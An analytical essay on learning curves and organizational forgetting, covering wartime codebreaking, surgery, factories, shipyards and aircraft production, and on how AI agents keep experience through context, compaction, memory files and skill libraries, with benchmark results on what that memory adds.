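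The knowledge was intact and had only become less useful, so none of this was organizational forgetting. Knowledge lost more of its usefulness when it depended on something that had changed. Banburismus depended on the size of the search, and a 26-fold increase ended its use on this network. Familiarity with how German sailors phrased their reports stayed useful because the sailors had not changed. Better equipment can also make a skill redundant. Hut 8 gave up Banburismus altogether in September 1943, by which time it had enough bombes to try all 336 rotor orders.

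### Surgical teams and drug processes

Measurements are cleaner in medicine because hospitals can count similar operations on different patients. In *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning*, Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson (2001) followed cardiac surgery departments as they adopted a minimally invasive procedure. They analyzed operating times for 660 patients at 16 hospitals, using models that adjusted for differences between the operations. All the hospitals had well-regarded teams that had taken the same three-day course.

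Operating times generally fell with experience, but at very different rates across hospitals. According to INFORMS's *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001), the estimated time for a comparable operation by the fortieth case ranged from 143 minutes at the fastest hospital to 305 at the slowest. The fastest hospital had been slower than average for its first seven cases, but by the fiftieth its time had fallen to 132 minutes, against an average of 220.

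At that hospital the surgeon picked people who had worked well together and kept the trained team intact for the first fifteen operations. One of the slowest learners, a famous academic center, assigned whoever was available. Its surgeon told the researchers, "I try to do something new on every case." This pair of cases is suggestive, although the researchers chose it after seeing the results, and a surgeon who forms a stable team may differ in other ways too. (Huckman and Pisano later found that surgeons who worked at several hospitals carried little of their gain from one to another.)

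Experience with the old operation could hinder learning the new one, whereas the Shark blackout had made old skills useless for a time. *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2000) draws on 165 interviews with staff at the same 16 hospitals. Conventional heart surgery had very precise routines in which everyone knew their part, and these were a specific barrier to learning the new procedure, which required people to relearn how to work together.

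Faster operations also do not necessarily have better outcomes. *Multicenter Analysis of the Relationship Between Operative Team Familiarity* used records of adult heart operations from 2014 to 2021 and found that teams whose members had worked together more kept patients on the bypass machine for less time, but deaths and complications were no lower.

Laboratories sometimes learn before the repeated work starts. Pisano (1994), in *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, studied 23 projects in which drug companies worked out how to manufacture a new product. Some of the products were traditional chemical drugs, whose reactions chemists understand well enough to predict from a flask what will happen in a plant. Others came from biotechnology, where production was less well understood. More emphasis on laboratory experiments went with faster development for the chemical drugs, but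 it did not seem to save any time for the biotechnology drugs.

There were only 23 projects, split between two groups without random assignment, so the pattern could easily be due to chance or to differences between firms. The explanation is still plausible. Good theory lets a team cheaply learn some of what it would otherwise have to learn in production. Where theory is weak, the team can learn these lessons only by running the real process, so thinking harder beforehand helps less.

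Studies of research have to use much cruder measures. *Learning by Doing and the Locus of Innovative Capability in Biotechnology Research* estimated a learning curve from the patents of 20,886 scientists at 611 firms between 1970 and 2007. Patents give a large sample, but they vary enormously in value, and a firm with promising science will patent more and survive to accumulate more experience. A firm can also get better at patenting without getting better at finding drugs. Experts had expected biotechnology companies to be more productive in research than the large drug makers, but strategy+business reports that Pisano found they were not.

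### The cost of sequencing DNA

Genome sequencing seems an ideal case of learning in the laboratory, since the work is repetitive and its cost has fallen sharply. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the centers it funded. It fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $7 million in October 2007, $340,000 a year later and around $500 by 2022. These production costs exclude the development of new methods and much of the later analysis.

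Until 2007 the centers used versions of one technique, Sanger sequencing, and the cost fell about thirteenfold in six years. Practice must have contributed, as technicians wasted fewer samples and managers removed bottlenecks, but robots and better instruments arrived in the same period. From early 2008 the centers switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel, which cut the cost twentyfold in a year.

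Practice can have played only a small part in the second fall in cost. On a 90% learning curve, a twentyfold reduction takes about 28 doublings of cumulative output, which means multiplying all the sequencing ever done by more than 200 million. Even an 80% curve would need 13 doublings. The centers sequenced far more DNA than before, but their cumulative output did not grow nearly that much in one year. Experience with Sanger machines may have helped the engineers who designed their replacements, but it did not bring down the cost step by step.

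### Learning while the field gets harder

Research as a whole seems to be getting less productive, which is odd if practice makes research teams better. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the best-known evidence in 2020. They divided the rate of improvement in a field, such as the yearly growth in crop yields, by the number of researchers working on it. For the US economy, this ratio fell by about 5% a year, halving roughly every 13 years. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

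Their measure counts improvement in percentages, so doubling a chip from a billion transistors to two billion counts the same as doubling it from 1,000 transistors to 2,000, though it adds a million times as many. Measured by the number of transistors added, chip researchers have become far more productive. The percentage measure is reasonable if people care about sustained economic growth, but it is a poor measure of whether a particular team is better at its job than it was ten years ago.

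Another economist, Benjamin Jones, found that the age at which American inventors received their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, while teams were growing and individuals were specializing more narrowly. He attributes these trends to each generation having more to learn before it can add anything. Every new scientist has to do this learning separately, so it must be repeated each time a student replaces a retiring member of a laboratory. The equivalent learning for an AI model happens in training, and developers can then copy the trained model.

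A simple model shows how a team can keep learning while its results keep getting more expensive:

hours for project n = (hours for project 1) × (growth in difficulty) × n^(−b)

Suppose a laboratory finishes ten projects a year on a 90% curve, and that projects get 5% harder every year. Hours per project fall until the third year, when they are about 7% lower than at the end of the first. By the seventh year the saving is gone, and by the twentieth each project takes about 60% more hours than at the end of the first. The laboratory is still learning throughout, and a new team starting on the same problems in year twenty would need more than twice as long. But someone who looked only at the hours would conclude that learning had stopped after the third year. Each doubling of experience takes longer than the last, while difficulty compounds every year, so under these assumptions hours per project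 always rise eventually, even with a much steeper learning curve.

Bletchley was in much the same position from 1943. The resources needed for each break stayed roughly level because the staff improved while German precautions made the ciphers harder to break.

### Which parts of research resemble production

Research projects include a lot of repeated work, such as preparing samples, running instruments, cleaning data, writing code to launch experiments and checking results for familiar errors. These tasks should follow ordinary learning curves, as the bombe runs and the heart operations did, and much of the improvement can go into equipment and written procedures. The time saved on the whole project depends on how much of it these tasks make up. If 60% of the first project's hours follow an 85% curve and the other 40% never change, the hundredth project still takes about 60% as long as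 the first. This is equivalent to a curve of about 93% for the whole project, and no amount of practice can bring the total below 40% of the first project's time.

Other problems have to be solved only once, as when Turing worked out before the end of 1939 how the naval indicator system functioned. The same is true of choosing a new question or noticing that an accepted theory is wrong. Teams may well get better at this kind of work, but there are too few comparable attempts to measure by how much. The sequencing record suggests that one new idea can matter more than years of practice with the old method.

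Judgment about which lead to follow is the hardest part to classify. Hut 8's quick return to breaking Shark in 1943 depended on knowing what U-boat captains tended to report and on having watched earlier guesses succeed or fail. Each guess was new, so this was not repetition, but it drew on past cases that an equally talented newcomer would not have known. This kind of experience stays useful as long as new problems come from the same source as the old ones, so a laboratory loses more of it by changing its field than by changing its equipment.

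## Where an organization keeps its experience and how it loses it

A laboratory that switches fields loses experience because its old lessons no longer apply. Organizations also lose lessons that are still useful, for example when the people who learned them leave. How much they lose depends a good deal on where they keep what they have learned.

An organization keeps its experience mainly in three places. The first is people's skill, such as a riveter's speed or a codebreaker's sense of how a U-boat captain would word a report. The second is tools and layout, including machines, jigs, software and the arrangement of the shop floor. The third is routines and records, which are the agreed ways of doing a job and the manuals, checklists and logs that describe them. The organization theorists Levitt and March (1988) wrote of a collective memory that "often endures but is sometimes lost".

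An AI workforce with fixed weights can't keep experience in the workers themselves, but it can still build tools and write things down. How much of the human gain it could match therefore depends on how much of that gain is stored outside people's heads. Economists have tried to estimate this mainly by studying cases where the people changed and the workplace stayed the same, or where the workplace changed and the people stayed.

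### A second shift at a car plant

In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used records of defects at hundreds of steps along the line in a major carmaker's assembly plant. At the start of a new production year, the plant averaged about 75 defects per car. Eight weeks later the average was about 25, and it then fell more slowly.

The plant began the year with one shift and added a second some weeks later. The second crew had much less practice on the new cars, but its defect rate was close to the first shift's almost from the beginning. If the gain lay in workers' skill, that rate should have started far higher. Similarly, defects rose only slightly when many regular workers were absent, even though substitutes lacked their practice at the job. The two shifts also tended to have trouble at the same stations, which suggests that the remaining faults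 lay in the equipment, the parts or the design of the step.

Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of the knowledge was "not retained by plant workers", even though the workers were an important channel for learning. For instance, a worker might report that a door seal kept slipping, and an engineer would then change the seal, the tool or the instructions for everyone.

Epple, Argote and Murphy found a similar result in 1996 at a North American truck plant, in *An Empirical Investigation of the Microstructure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer Through Learning by Doing*. This plant also added a second shift, mostly of new employees, who used the same building, line and tools. Within weeks the new shift reached a level of productivity that had taken the first shift many months. Epple and colleagues extended the learning curve so that one shift's knowledge could include a fraction of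 the other's, and found that most of what the first shift had learned carried over.

We can't tell from either plant whether the tools or the procedures held the knowledge, because the second shift inherited both. Some of it may also have been in the heads of supervisors and engineers who dealt with both shifts. That part would be harder for an AI workforce to reproduce, because it can keep the corrected tool and instructions, but no instance will remember last month's trouble with the door seals unless somebody wrote it down.

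### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

*The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) compared how the same heart surgeons performed at different hospitals. It covered about 38,000 bypass operations in Pennsylvania, where many surgeons operated at more than one hospital while the anesthesiologists, nurses and technicians around them worked for only one. The study measured performance by the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

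A surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, but not with the number recently done at other hospitals. Healthcare Economist (2009) quotes the tentative explanation that surgeons become familiar with "the assets of a given organization", which would include its staff, equipment and ways of working.

The surgeons were already fully trained, and the study measured only what a few more months of practice added. A surgeon with twenty years' experience surely takes most of that skill to any hospital. The practice also may not have caused all of the improvement, since doctors could have referred more patients to surgeons who were already doing well at a particular hospital. Still, the surgeons are a fair comparison for a trained AI model, which also arrives with a lot of general skill and has mostly local things left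 to learn.

In both the car plant and the hospitals, much of the gain from recent practice did not move with the individual. Newcomers at the plant could pick it up, and the second shift got most of the first shift's gain almost at once, but a surgeon had to build up experience at each hospital case by case.

The nature of the work probably explains most of this difference. An assembly line divides a job into hundreds of short steps, so an engineer can correct one step once and everyone benefits. A heart operation depends on several people adjusting to one another, and nobody can build that adjustment into the equipment. The car plant also counted defects at each station, so managers knew what to fix. A hospital's death rate is a much poorer guide, because deaths are rare and their causes are often unclear. The carmaker had also built a system for turning workers' observations into changes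 to the line. Where experience ends up therefore depends partly on how much an organization spends on capturing what its workers know.

### Knowing who knows what

A surgeon at a hospital learns which nurse spots trouble early and which technician understands the new pump. Psychologists call a team's shared knowledge of who knows what "transactive memory," a term Daniel Wegner introduced in the 1980s. It lets each member remember less, because they know whom to ask for the rest. Transactive memory does not fit neatly into the three stores, since it exists in people's heads but is of little use once the team breaks up.

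Liang, Moreland and Argote tested the idea in 1995 with students who learned to assemble a radio from a kit. Some trained in groups of three and others alone. A week later everyone built the radio from memory in a group of three, and the groups that had trained together remembered more and made fewer mistakes. In a follow-up experiment, some people trained in one group and then worked in another. They did no better than people who had trained alone, so the advantage came from knowing those particular teammates rather than from general practice at teamwork.

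When someone leaves, a team can therefore lose more than that person's skill. In a 2007 experiment by Lewis, Belliveau, Herndon and Keller, groups with some new members performed worse than groups that had stayed together. The remaining members tended to keep their old division of labor even when it did not suit the newcomer. The problem was smaller when they were asked, before starting, to think about who knew what. This helps explain the success of Pisano's fastest surgical team, which stayed together for its first fifteen operations.

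Copies of one AI model start with the same skills, so they have less need to learn who is good at what. They still need to find out which copy has already run a certain experiment and where the files are, which is possible only if a person or program puts that information where the other copies will see it.

### The arithmetic of forgetting

Argote, Beckman and Epple, in their 1990 paper on the Liberty shipyards, replaced the count of all past units with a knowledge stock that shrinks over time:

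K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

K(t) is the knowledge stock in month t, q is monthly output, and λ (lambda) is the share of the stock that the organization retains from one month to the next. K replaces n in Wright's formula. If λ is 1, the organization forgets nothing and K equals cumulative output.

Suppose a yard retains 75% of its stock of experience each month and builds nothing new. It has 75% of January's stock left in February, 56% in March, and about 3% (0.75^12) the following January. Productivity falls proportionally less than the stock, because hours per ship depend on how many times the stock has halved. A fall to 3% is about five halvings, which raises hours per ship by roughly 70% on a 90% learning curve.

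Under this formula even a busy yard eventually stops improving. With steady output, the stock levels off at the point where each month's loss equals each month's production:

K = q / (1 − λ)

If a yard launches ten ships a month, its stock of knowledge levels off at 40 ships' worth when it keeps 75% of that stock from one month to the next (λ = 0.75), and at 250 when it keeps 96% (λ = 0.96), however many ships it has built in total. If the yard then halves its output, the stock gradually falls by half and hours per ship rise by 11% on a 90% learning curve. Economies of scale would also make hours per ship rise when output falls, so their effect is easy to confuse with forgetting.

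### The dispute over the Liberty ships

Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated that the Liberty yards retained only about 75% of their knowledge each month. At that rate, a yard that stood idle for a year would retain roughly 3%, the figure in the example. They also found that later yards started out more productive than the early ones had, but that yards did not appear to benefit from each other's learning once they were in production.

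Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used data he had assembled from the National Archives and estimated far lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". The richer records allowed him to control for changes in the mix of ships that a yard was building. A yard that switches to a more difficult design needs more hours even if its people remember everything, and a model that omits the switch will count the extra hours as forgetting. The late rise in hours at the four largest yards could easily be misread this way. Thompson had earlier found a similar error in estimates of learning at Calship, which attributed to experience the effects of new capital and lower quality.

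Thompson's estimate deserves more weight for the Liberty ships because it uses better data. It is a weaker guide to other industries because the program lasted only about four years and the yards worked as fast as they could for most of that time, so they had little opportunity to forget.

### The Lockheed L-1011

Wartime and other military orders tend to keep output steady, and Benkard points out in *Learning and Forgetting* that steady output makes forgetting hard to detect. The same records may fit a 20% fall in hours per doubling with no forgetting, or a 25% fall with 5% forgetting. Benkard therefore studied the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a commercial airliner whose sales rose and fell with the air travel market of the 1970s. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates from 4 to 42 a year.

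At first, labor hours for the L-1011 fell as the learning curve predicts. The 112th airplane took 226,000 hours of direct labor, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Hours then rose to a second peak at the 181st airplane, in March 1980. The simple learning curve cannot produce this rise, because cumulative output can only grow. Economies of scale do not explain it either, because hours peaked when the rate of output was also near a peak.

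When Benkard added forgetting to the model, the unexplained variation fell by about four fifths. The best estimate was that Lockheed retained 96% of its knowledge stock each month, or 61% over a year. Benkard thought that most of the learning in aircraft assembly was in the workers because, unlike on a car line, a crew may spend up to four weeks on a single assembly and rarely repeats a task. This makes layoffs expensive. A union agreement made the losses worse by giving senior workers the right to take better jobs as they opened up and to displace junior workers during layoffs. One opening could move up to ten people into jobs that were new to them, so Lockheed could lose skill at a task even when the skilled person stayed with the company.

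In 1978 Lockheed began building a new version of the L-1011, the L-1011-500, alongside the older ones. It had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment and galley. Benkard gave each type its own knowledge stock, and estimated that building one airplane of one type added only 0.70 of a unit to the other type's stock. With a learning exponent of 0.63, the first -500 needed 0.70^(−0.63), or about 1.25, times the labor of an older version built at that point. Building the two types in equal numbers would have kept labor hours about 11% higher for both than building only one type. The 0.70 estimate is the least stable of Benkard's main estimates, and other versions of the model give values as high as 0.79, but all of them suggest that a fairly modest redesign caused a real setback.

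In the model, a firm forgets as time passes, so building faster lowers the average hours per airplane. Benkard calculated that a single version built at 20 a year would have taken an average of 374,000 hours per airplane, and that building the same number at 40 a year would have cut the average to 325,000.

In *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) dispute how much of this was forgetting. Two of them had analyzed costs at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's competitor, and knew what tended to go wrong on an assembly line. According to Clement's *Is forgetting a problem?* (2011), they first looked at costs around strikes on the L-1011 and the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, and found that costs rose only slightly and soon returned to normal. They then built a model that included strikes, parts shortages, and grounded airliners, whose owners sometimes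 asked for parts from unfinished planes. The model closely matched the MD-80's costs without any organizational forgetting, and forgetting played a much smaller role in its explanation of the L-1011's costs.

The strikes are a weak test of Benkard's rate, because at that rate a three-month stoppage would leave 88% of the knowledge stock and raise hours by about 8%, which is also a slight increase. Parts shortages are a more serious objection, because Benkard's model has no measure of them. But Kleiner and colleagues had no figures for Lockheed's shortages either and used a substitute, so their results for the L-1011 are less convincing than those for the MD-80. Benkard's 96% a month is a reasonable low-end estimate of what Lockheed retained.

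### People who leave and skills that fade

None of these studies could follow individual workers, so they could not separate knowledge lost when people left from knowledge that faded in those who stayed. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separated the two for ambulance crews in Mississippi. State records identified the paramedic on every run, so the study could reconstruct each person's experience from about 613,000 trauma runs between 1991 and 2005. It measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at a hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers sent whichever crew was close and available, so the best paramedics were unlikely to be systematically getting the hardest cases.

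Ambulance companies retained about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, which leaves about 25% after a year. David and Brachet found that 77% of the experience of current staff carried over each quarter, compared with 37% of the experience of people who had left. They attributed about 62% of the forgetting to turnover and the rest to fading skill. Earlier researchers had mostly measured turnover by hiring and separation rates, which count the loss of a veteran the same as the loss of a beginner. These rates added almost no explanatory power in the ambulance data, which may be one reason earlier evidence on turnover was so mixed.

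A paramedic with 50% more experience was only about 40 seconds faster, so a company could lose most of its knowledge and its crews would reach the hospital only a minute or two later.

| Setting | Retained each month | Retained after a year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote, Beckman and Epple | 75% | 3% | 2.4 months |
| Ambulance companies, David and Brachet | 89% | 24% | 6 months |
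| L-1011, Benkard | 96% | 61% | 17 months |
| Liberty ships, Thompson | Possibly all | Possibly all | No clear loss |

*Share of the knowledge stock that remains if no new experience replaces it. The monthly figure for ambulances is a conversion from the quarterly estimate.*

A stateless AI workforce is an extreme case of turnover, because every worker leaves after every task. The closest human figure for how much experience it would keep comes from paramedics who had left, whose organizations retained 37% of that experience each quarter, or about 2% after a year. By contrast, the second shift at the car plant had nearly all of the gain with hardly any of the original workers. Ambulance crews work alone in unpredictable conditions and leave little for their successors to use, whereas the carmaker had spent heavily on preserving what its workers learned. An AI workforce has one advantage over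 both, because the skill in its weights does not fade when it is idle.

### Which store loses knowledge fastest

*Does organizational forgetting affect vendor quality performance?* (2015) covers 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers of car parts to one carmaker. Each year, the suppliers lost more than 16% of their quality gains from experience and 13% of their gains from deliberate improvement projects. Knowledge held in technology lasted longer than knowledge held in routines or people.

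*Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Quality Knowledge Gained Through Spillover?* (2020) looks at 191 suppliers that sold similar parts to a carmaker and to a manufacturer of commercial vehicles. At 93 of them, lessons from work with one customer also improved the parts for the other. These spillover gains eroded by 19% a year, compared with 11% for gains from working with the supplier directly. Knowledge held in routines eroded faster than knowledge held in technology or people.

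Both results fit the same ranking, in which technology keeps knowledge best, followed by people and then routines. That is slightly discouraging for an AI workforce, because written procedures are what it can accumulate most easily. But factory routines probably decay largely for human reasons, such as new employees never reading the manual and supervisors no longer checking. An AI instance can receive the whole procedure at the start of every session, although it may still fail to follow it, and the procedure can go out of date. Turning the lesson into a tool removes some of that risk, because a script that rejects badly formatted data will keep doing so even if everyone forgets why it was needed.

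## How an AI instance carries experience forward in context and written memory

A script or written procedure helps later instances only if someone saves it and an instance that needs it reads it at the right time. Saving everything is rarely practical, since one long task can produce several books' worth of commands, results and reasoning, so developers have built various methods for deciding what to keep.

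### Ways of storing experience outside the weights

The simplest method is to keep the full history in the context window. The model reads every earlier request, command and result before each new step, so nobody has to decide what to keep, and a detail that looked trivial is still there if it turns out to be important. This gets expensive because the model rereads the whole history each time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text, usually a word or part of one), the model reads about 10 million tokens over a hundred steps. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but the window still fills up eventually.

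In compaction, the model summarizes its work so far when the context reaches a set length, then continues from the summary instead of the full history. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this automatically. The model selects what to include, usually before it is clear what later work will require, and the rest drops out of its context.

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models repeatedly play an obscure board game, shows that the timing of compaction can matter a lot. Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at about 90% of each model's window. With the earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower, and three other models did slightly better. A longer history is therefore not always an advantage, even when it fits in the window.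 OpenAI has tried to reduce what compaction loses by letting its GPT-6 Astra model search earlier messages and command results for facts it did not write down. OpenAI announced the feature as experimental and planned to make it the default for Astra in Codex within weeks.

With a notepad, the model selects what to keep throughout the task. It edits a page of notes at every turn, and the software puts that page at the start of the next step. The notes stay short, which can save money, but the model has to identify a useful fact when it first appears.

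Mem0, a memory system, selects what to store and retrieve so that the working model doesn't have to. After each step, the software extracts short statements about what happened and stores them. Before the next step, it searches the store and adds the entries closest in meaning to the current problem to the model's context. Asawa and colleagues used ten entries in their tests. A fact can be lost if the software never extracts it, or if the software stores it but retrieves other entries instead.

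ACE (agentic context engineering) keeps a growing playbook of lessons and updates it after each problem. It was by far the most expensive method that Asawa and colleagues tested. A full run of their benchmark cost $63 with ACE, compared with $18 when the same model kept the full history in context.

A skill library is more selective. A skill is a document with instructions for a kind of task, such as extracting figures from an annual report, and the agent can write one after finishing a task and revise it later. Most details of the original case are lost, which is harmful if the procedure is less general than it seemed. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this in a twelve-round series of code repairs, keeping the proposed skills, the decisions about which to accept and the completed tasks the same while changing which tasks could retrieve a skill. That change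 alone determined whether a locally useful skill raised or lowered overall performance.

Current products increasingly keep memory in ordinary files. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an agent that reads and edits a memory folder with the same commands it uses for other work. Several agents can share a memory store, and a company can keep one store read-only for everyone and give each user a separate store that agents can edit. A log records which agent and session wrote each memory, and developers can restore earlier versions. This makes memories easier to trace than instructions in a factory manual that doesn't record who added them.

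In the same announcement, one customer, the Japanese internet company Rakuten, claims 97% fewer first-pass errors, with 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency. Another, Wisedocs, which checks documents, claims that memory made verification 30% faster. Neither claim includes the number of errors or documents, or a description of the comparison. A team whose agents kept making one easily corrected mistake could honestly report a 97% drop in errors, so these figures are weak evidence about what memory adds in general.

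### The gain metric and a database that changes

Continual Learning Bench provides much better evidence because it runs each system with and without its earlier experience. (Tencent's similarly named CL-bench is a separate test of whether models can apply new knowledge supplied in their context.) Asawa and colleagues built six tasks totaling 301 problems, and two or three specialists checked that each task was realistic and rewarded accumulated knowledge.

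In one task, the agent receives 90 radio scans and reports which channels are in use, including those whose transmitters are temporarily silent. In another, it forecasts demand at three furniture stores, but each time it sees only one store's sales for the past year. A software task consists of 19 real bugs from two Python projects. In the poker task, the agent plays 120 hands against opponents with fixed, exploitable habits. In a medical task, it estimates survival for 36 groups of patients using five studies of a fictional disease, each of which enrolled a biased sample. The last task uses the database of product reviews with the cryptic table names.

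To combine such different scores, Asawa and colleagues express each gain as a share of the headroom, or room for improvement:

normalized gain = (average stateful score − average stateless score) / (maximum score − average stateless score)

A normalized gain of 100% would take the system to the maximum score, and a negative gain means it did worse with its experience than without it.

In the database task, a correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the 15 exploratory queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer scores zero. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, scored 8.2 out of 40 when it started each question from scratch and 22.05 when it could draw on earlier questions. The gain was 13.85 out of a possible 31.8, or 44%. Efficiency was only part of the benefit. The top-ranked system, which used Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, often scored zero on a question when it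 had no earlier work to consult, and experience mostly prevented these failures.

After question 20, the database goes through a migration like those in real companies. The Electronics table gets a new column of updated prices, but the old price column stays. Office Products gets a new column for verified purchases, with entries for only 70% of the rows. The review dates for Musical Instruments move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original timestamps disappear. The Musical Instruments attributes table gets a new name and loses some rows, and a new table takes its place.

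Some of these changes would make an old query fail with an error message, so the agent would at least know that something is wrong. The duplicate price column is more dangerous because an agent with a note about where to find Electronics prices can run its old query, get a believable number and submit the wrong answer. An agent without the note would have to inspect the table, where it would see both columns. Without the stateless comparison, we couldn't tell whether harder questions or outdated notes caused a bad score after the migration.

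### Full history against dedicated memory systems

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context had the highest normalized gain of the twelve systems, at 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the context outperforms dedicated memory systems. The averages support this for some memory systems, but results on individual tasks are more mixed.

| Task | Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | Full history, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | Notepad, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
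|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 71% | 57% | 42% | 53% | 13% |
| Database | 25% | 24% | 36% | 19% | 7% |
| Radio channels | 24% | 38% | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| Software bugs | 23% | 7% | 27% | 6% | 18% |
| Patient survival | 7% | −2% | −3% | −48% | 13% |
| Poker | 3% | −4% | −2% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25% | 20% | 20% | 8% | 9% |
| Cost of a full run | $30 | $18 | $18 | $14 | $63 |

*Share of headroom captured. Task figures calculated from the total scores and gains that Asawa and colleagues report.*

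With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and the full history produced the same average gain at the same cost. Mem0 did better on the database and the software bugs, perhaps because the useful knowledge there is separate facts, such as the name of a table or the command that runs the tests. Full history did better on radio channels and sales, perhaps because the agent has to combine many observations there. These explanations are guesses, and the margins of error are wide. For GPT-5.4 with its full history, the average gain could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 29%.

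The notepad's poor average with GPT-5.4 is mostly due to the patient survival task. Over the other five tasks, it captured 19% of the headroom, compared with 24% for the full history. ACE did badly almost everywhere and cost more than three times as much. These results are fairly strong evidence against expensive playbooks but weak evidence against memory systems as a group.

Compaction also worked well. Claude Code, which compacts its history automatically, gained 23.9% with Sonnet 4.6, well within the margin of error of the top system. Google's small Gemini 3 Flash model gained 16.4% with its full history for under $8, so useful learning can be cheap.

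The 25% is measured against maximum scores that no one could reach, so it does not mean a quarter of what a good human learner would gain. A perfect score on the database task requires answering every question, including the first, without a single exploratory query, and a perfect score on the radio task requires reporting channels that have hardly transmitted yet. Human baselines for some of the tasks are still in progress. The benchmark also favors full history because its tasks run to tens of problems, or 120 at most, whereas an agent that worked for months would fill any current context window many times over.

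The results are also getting old. In late November 2026, the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain still listed the same twelve systems, with no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. Its figures differ slightly from the paper's, with full history and Claude Code tied for the highest gain at 24.1%. None of the twelve systems changes its weights during use.

### Adapting to new conditions without losing old lessons

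An agent that learns from experience has to keep what is still true and change what is not. Asawa and colleagues measured how well each system did this by splitting the normalized gain into two parts, stability and plasticity. Stability is the part from the first problem after each change of conditions, when the agent has only earlier knowledge to rely on. Plasticity is the part from all the other problems, after the agent has had some feedback under the new conditions.

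In poker, for example, the agent plays 20 hands against an opponent who calls every bet, then 30 against an aggressive one, then faces the first opponent again. An agent with good plasticity would work out the aggressive player's habits within a few hands, and one with good stability would recognize the first opponent immediately on its return.

The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 showed the most stable learning overall but adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE and the full history with GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability, so nearly all of their gain came from repeated problems under the same conditions. The pattern makes sense, since a short page of notes favors general lessons and a complete history gives the model plenty of recent detail. But the stability figures rest on little data, as only five of the poker task's 120 hands measure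 stability, and an agent can't benefit from experience on the first of them.

The transcripts are more informative about how learning fails. In the sales task, an agent scored 0.945 and decided it had predicted too many sales of beds in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year for one king-size bed frame. The next score was barely different, at 0.936, but the agent concluded that it had predicted too few sales and forecast growth of 16% a year, from 321 in 2036 to 580 in 2040. Although it had years of earlier sales data, it twice changed a long-term forecast, each time because of a single score that did not identify which products' forecasts were wrong.

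Sometimes the agent has the right knowledge and doesn't use it. The fifteenth patient study did not record the variables that defined 28 of the 36 groups, but the agent had seen such variables in earlier studies. It dismissed those groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and submitted identical survival rates for all 28. It scored 0.005, when perfect knowledge would have scored about 0.16. Asawa and colleagues present this as a failure of plasticity, though ignoring evidence from earlier studies seems to be a problem with reuse. The two measures evidently do not separate the underlying abilities very cleanly.

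In the database task, agents often formed a wrong belief about the data in the first few questions and kept it even after feedback that their answers were incorrect. They gave too little weight to repeated corrections, which seems to be the opposite of what happened with the bed frame, where the agent gave too much weight to the latest score. A larger memory would not fix either problem, because both come from weighing evidence badly.

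Memory can even make a good player worse. Over the 120 hands, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of poker stakes) when it played each hand without memory, but only 115 with its notepad. It may have kept applying lessons about one opponent to the next, an obvious risk in a task where the opponent changes four times.

### Skill libraries and professional work

Skills should suit professional work, where the same procedures recur. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields: healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. The tasks went from easy to hard, and later ones could draw on procedures from earlier ones. After each task, the agent saw the evaluator's feedback and could write or revise skills.

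Agents that kept their experience did better than agents that started each task afresh in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, counting only tasks on which both produced a valid answer. Their average score was 0.078 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a relative improvement of about 17%.

Most of this improvement did not depend on the skills. Guan and colleagues ran two of the models in three of the fields with the same history and feedback, but did not let them write skills.

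| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Each task starts afresh | 0.469 |
| History and feedback only | 0.585 |
| History, feedback and a skill library | 0.582 |

*Two models in law, finance and healthcare.*

The better method depended on the type of task, which the averages don't show. On tasks that required an exact answer, the skill library did better than plain history in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. On open-ended tasks, plain history did better in five of six. A written procedure helps an agent get a required format right every time, but it may lead the agent to apply an old solution to a new problem it doesn't fit.

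Some of the gain probably came from learning what the evaluator would accept. On healthcare tasks with exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% correct to 86%, with or without a skill library. It is unlikely to have learned that much medicine from a hundred tasks and more likely learned how to phrase its answers. That still counts as experience, and new employees spend plenty of time learning the same kind of thing, but it would not help with a different evaluator.

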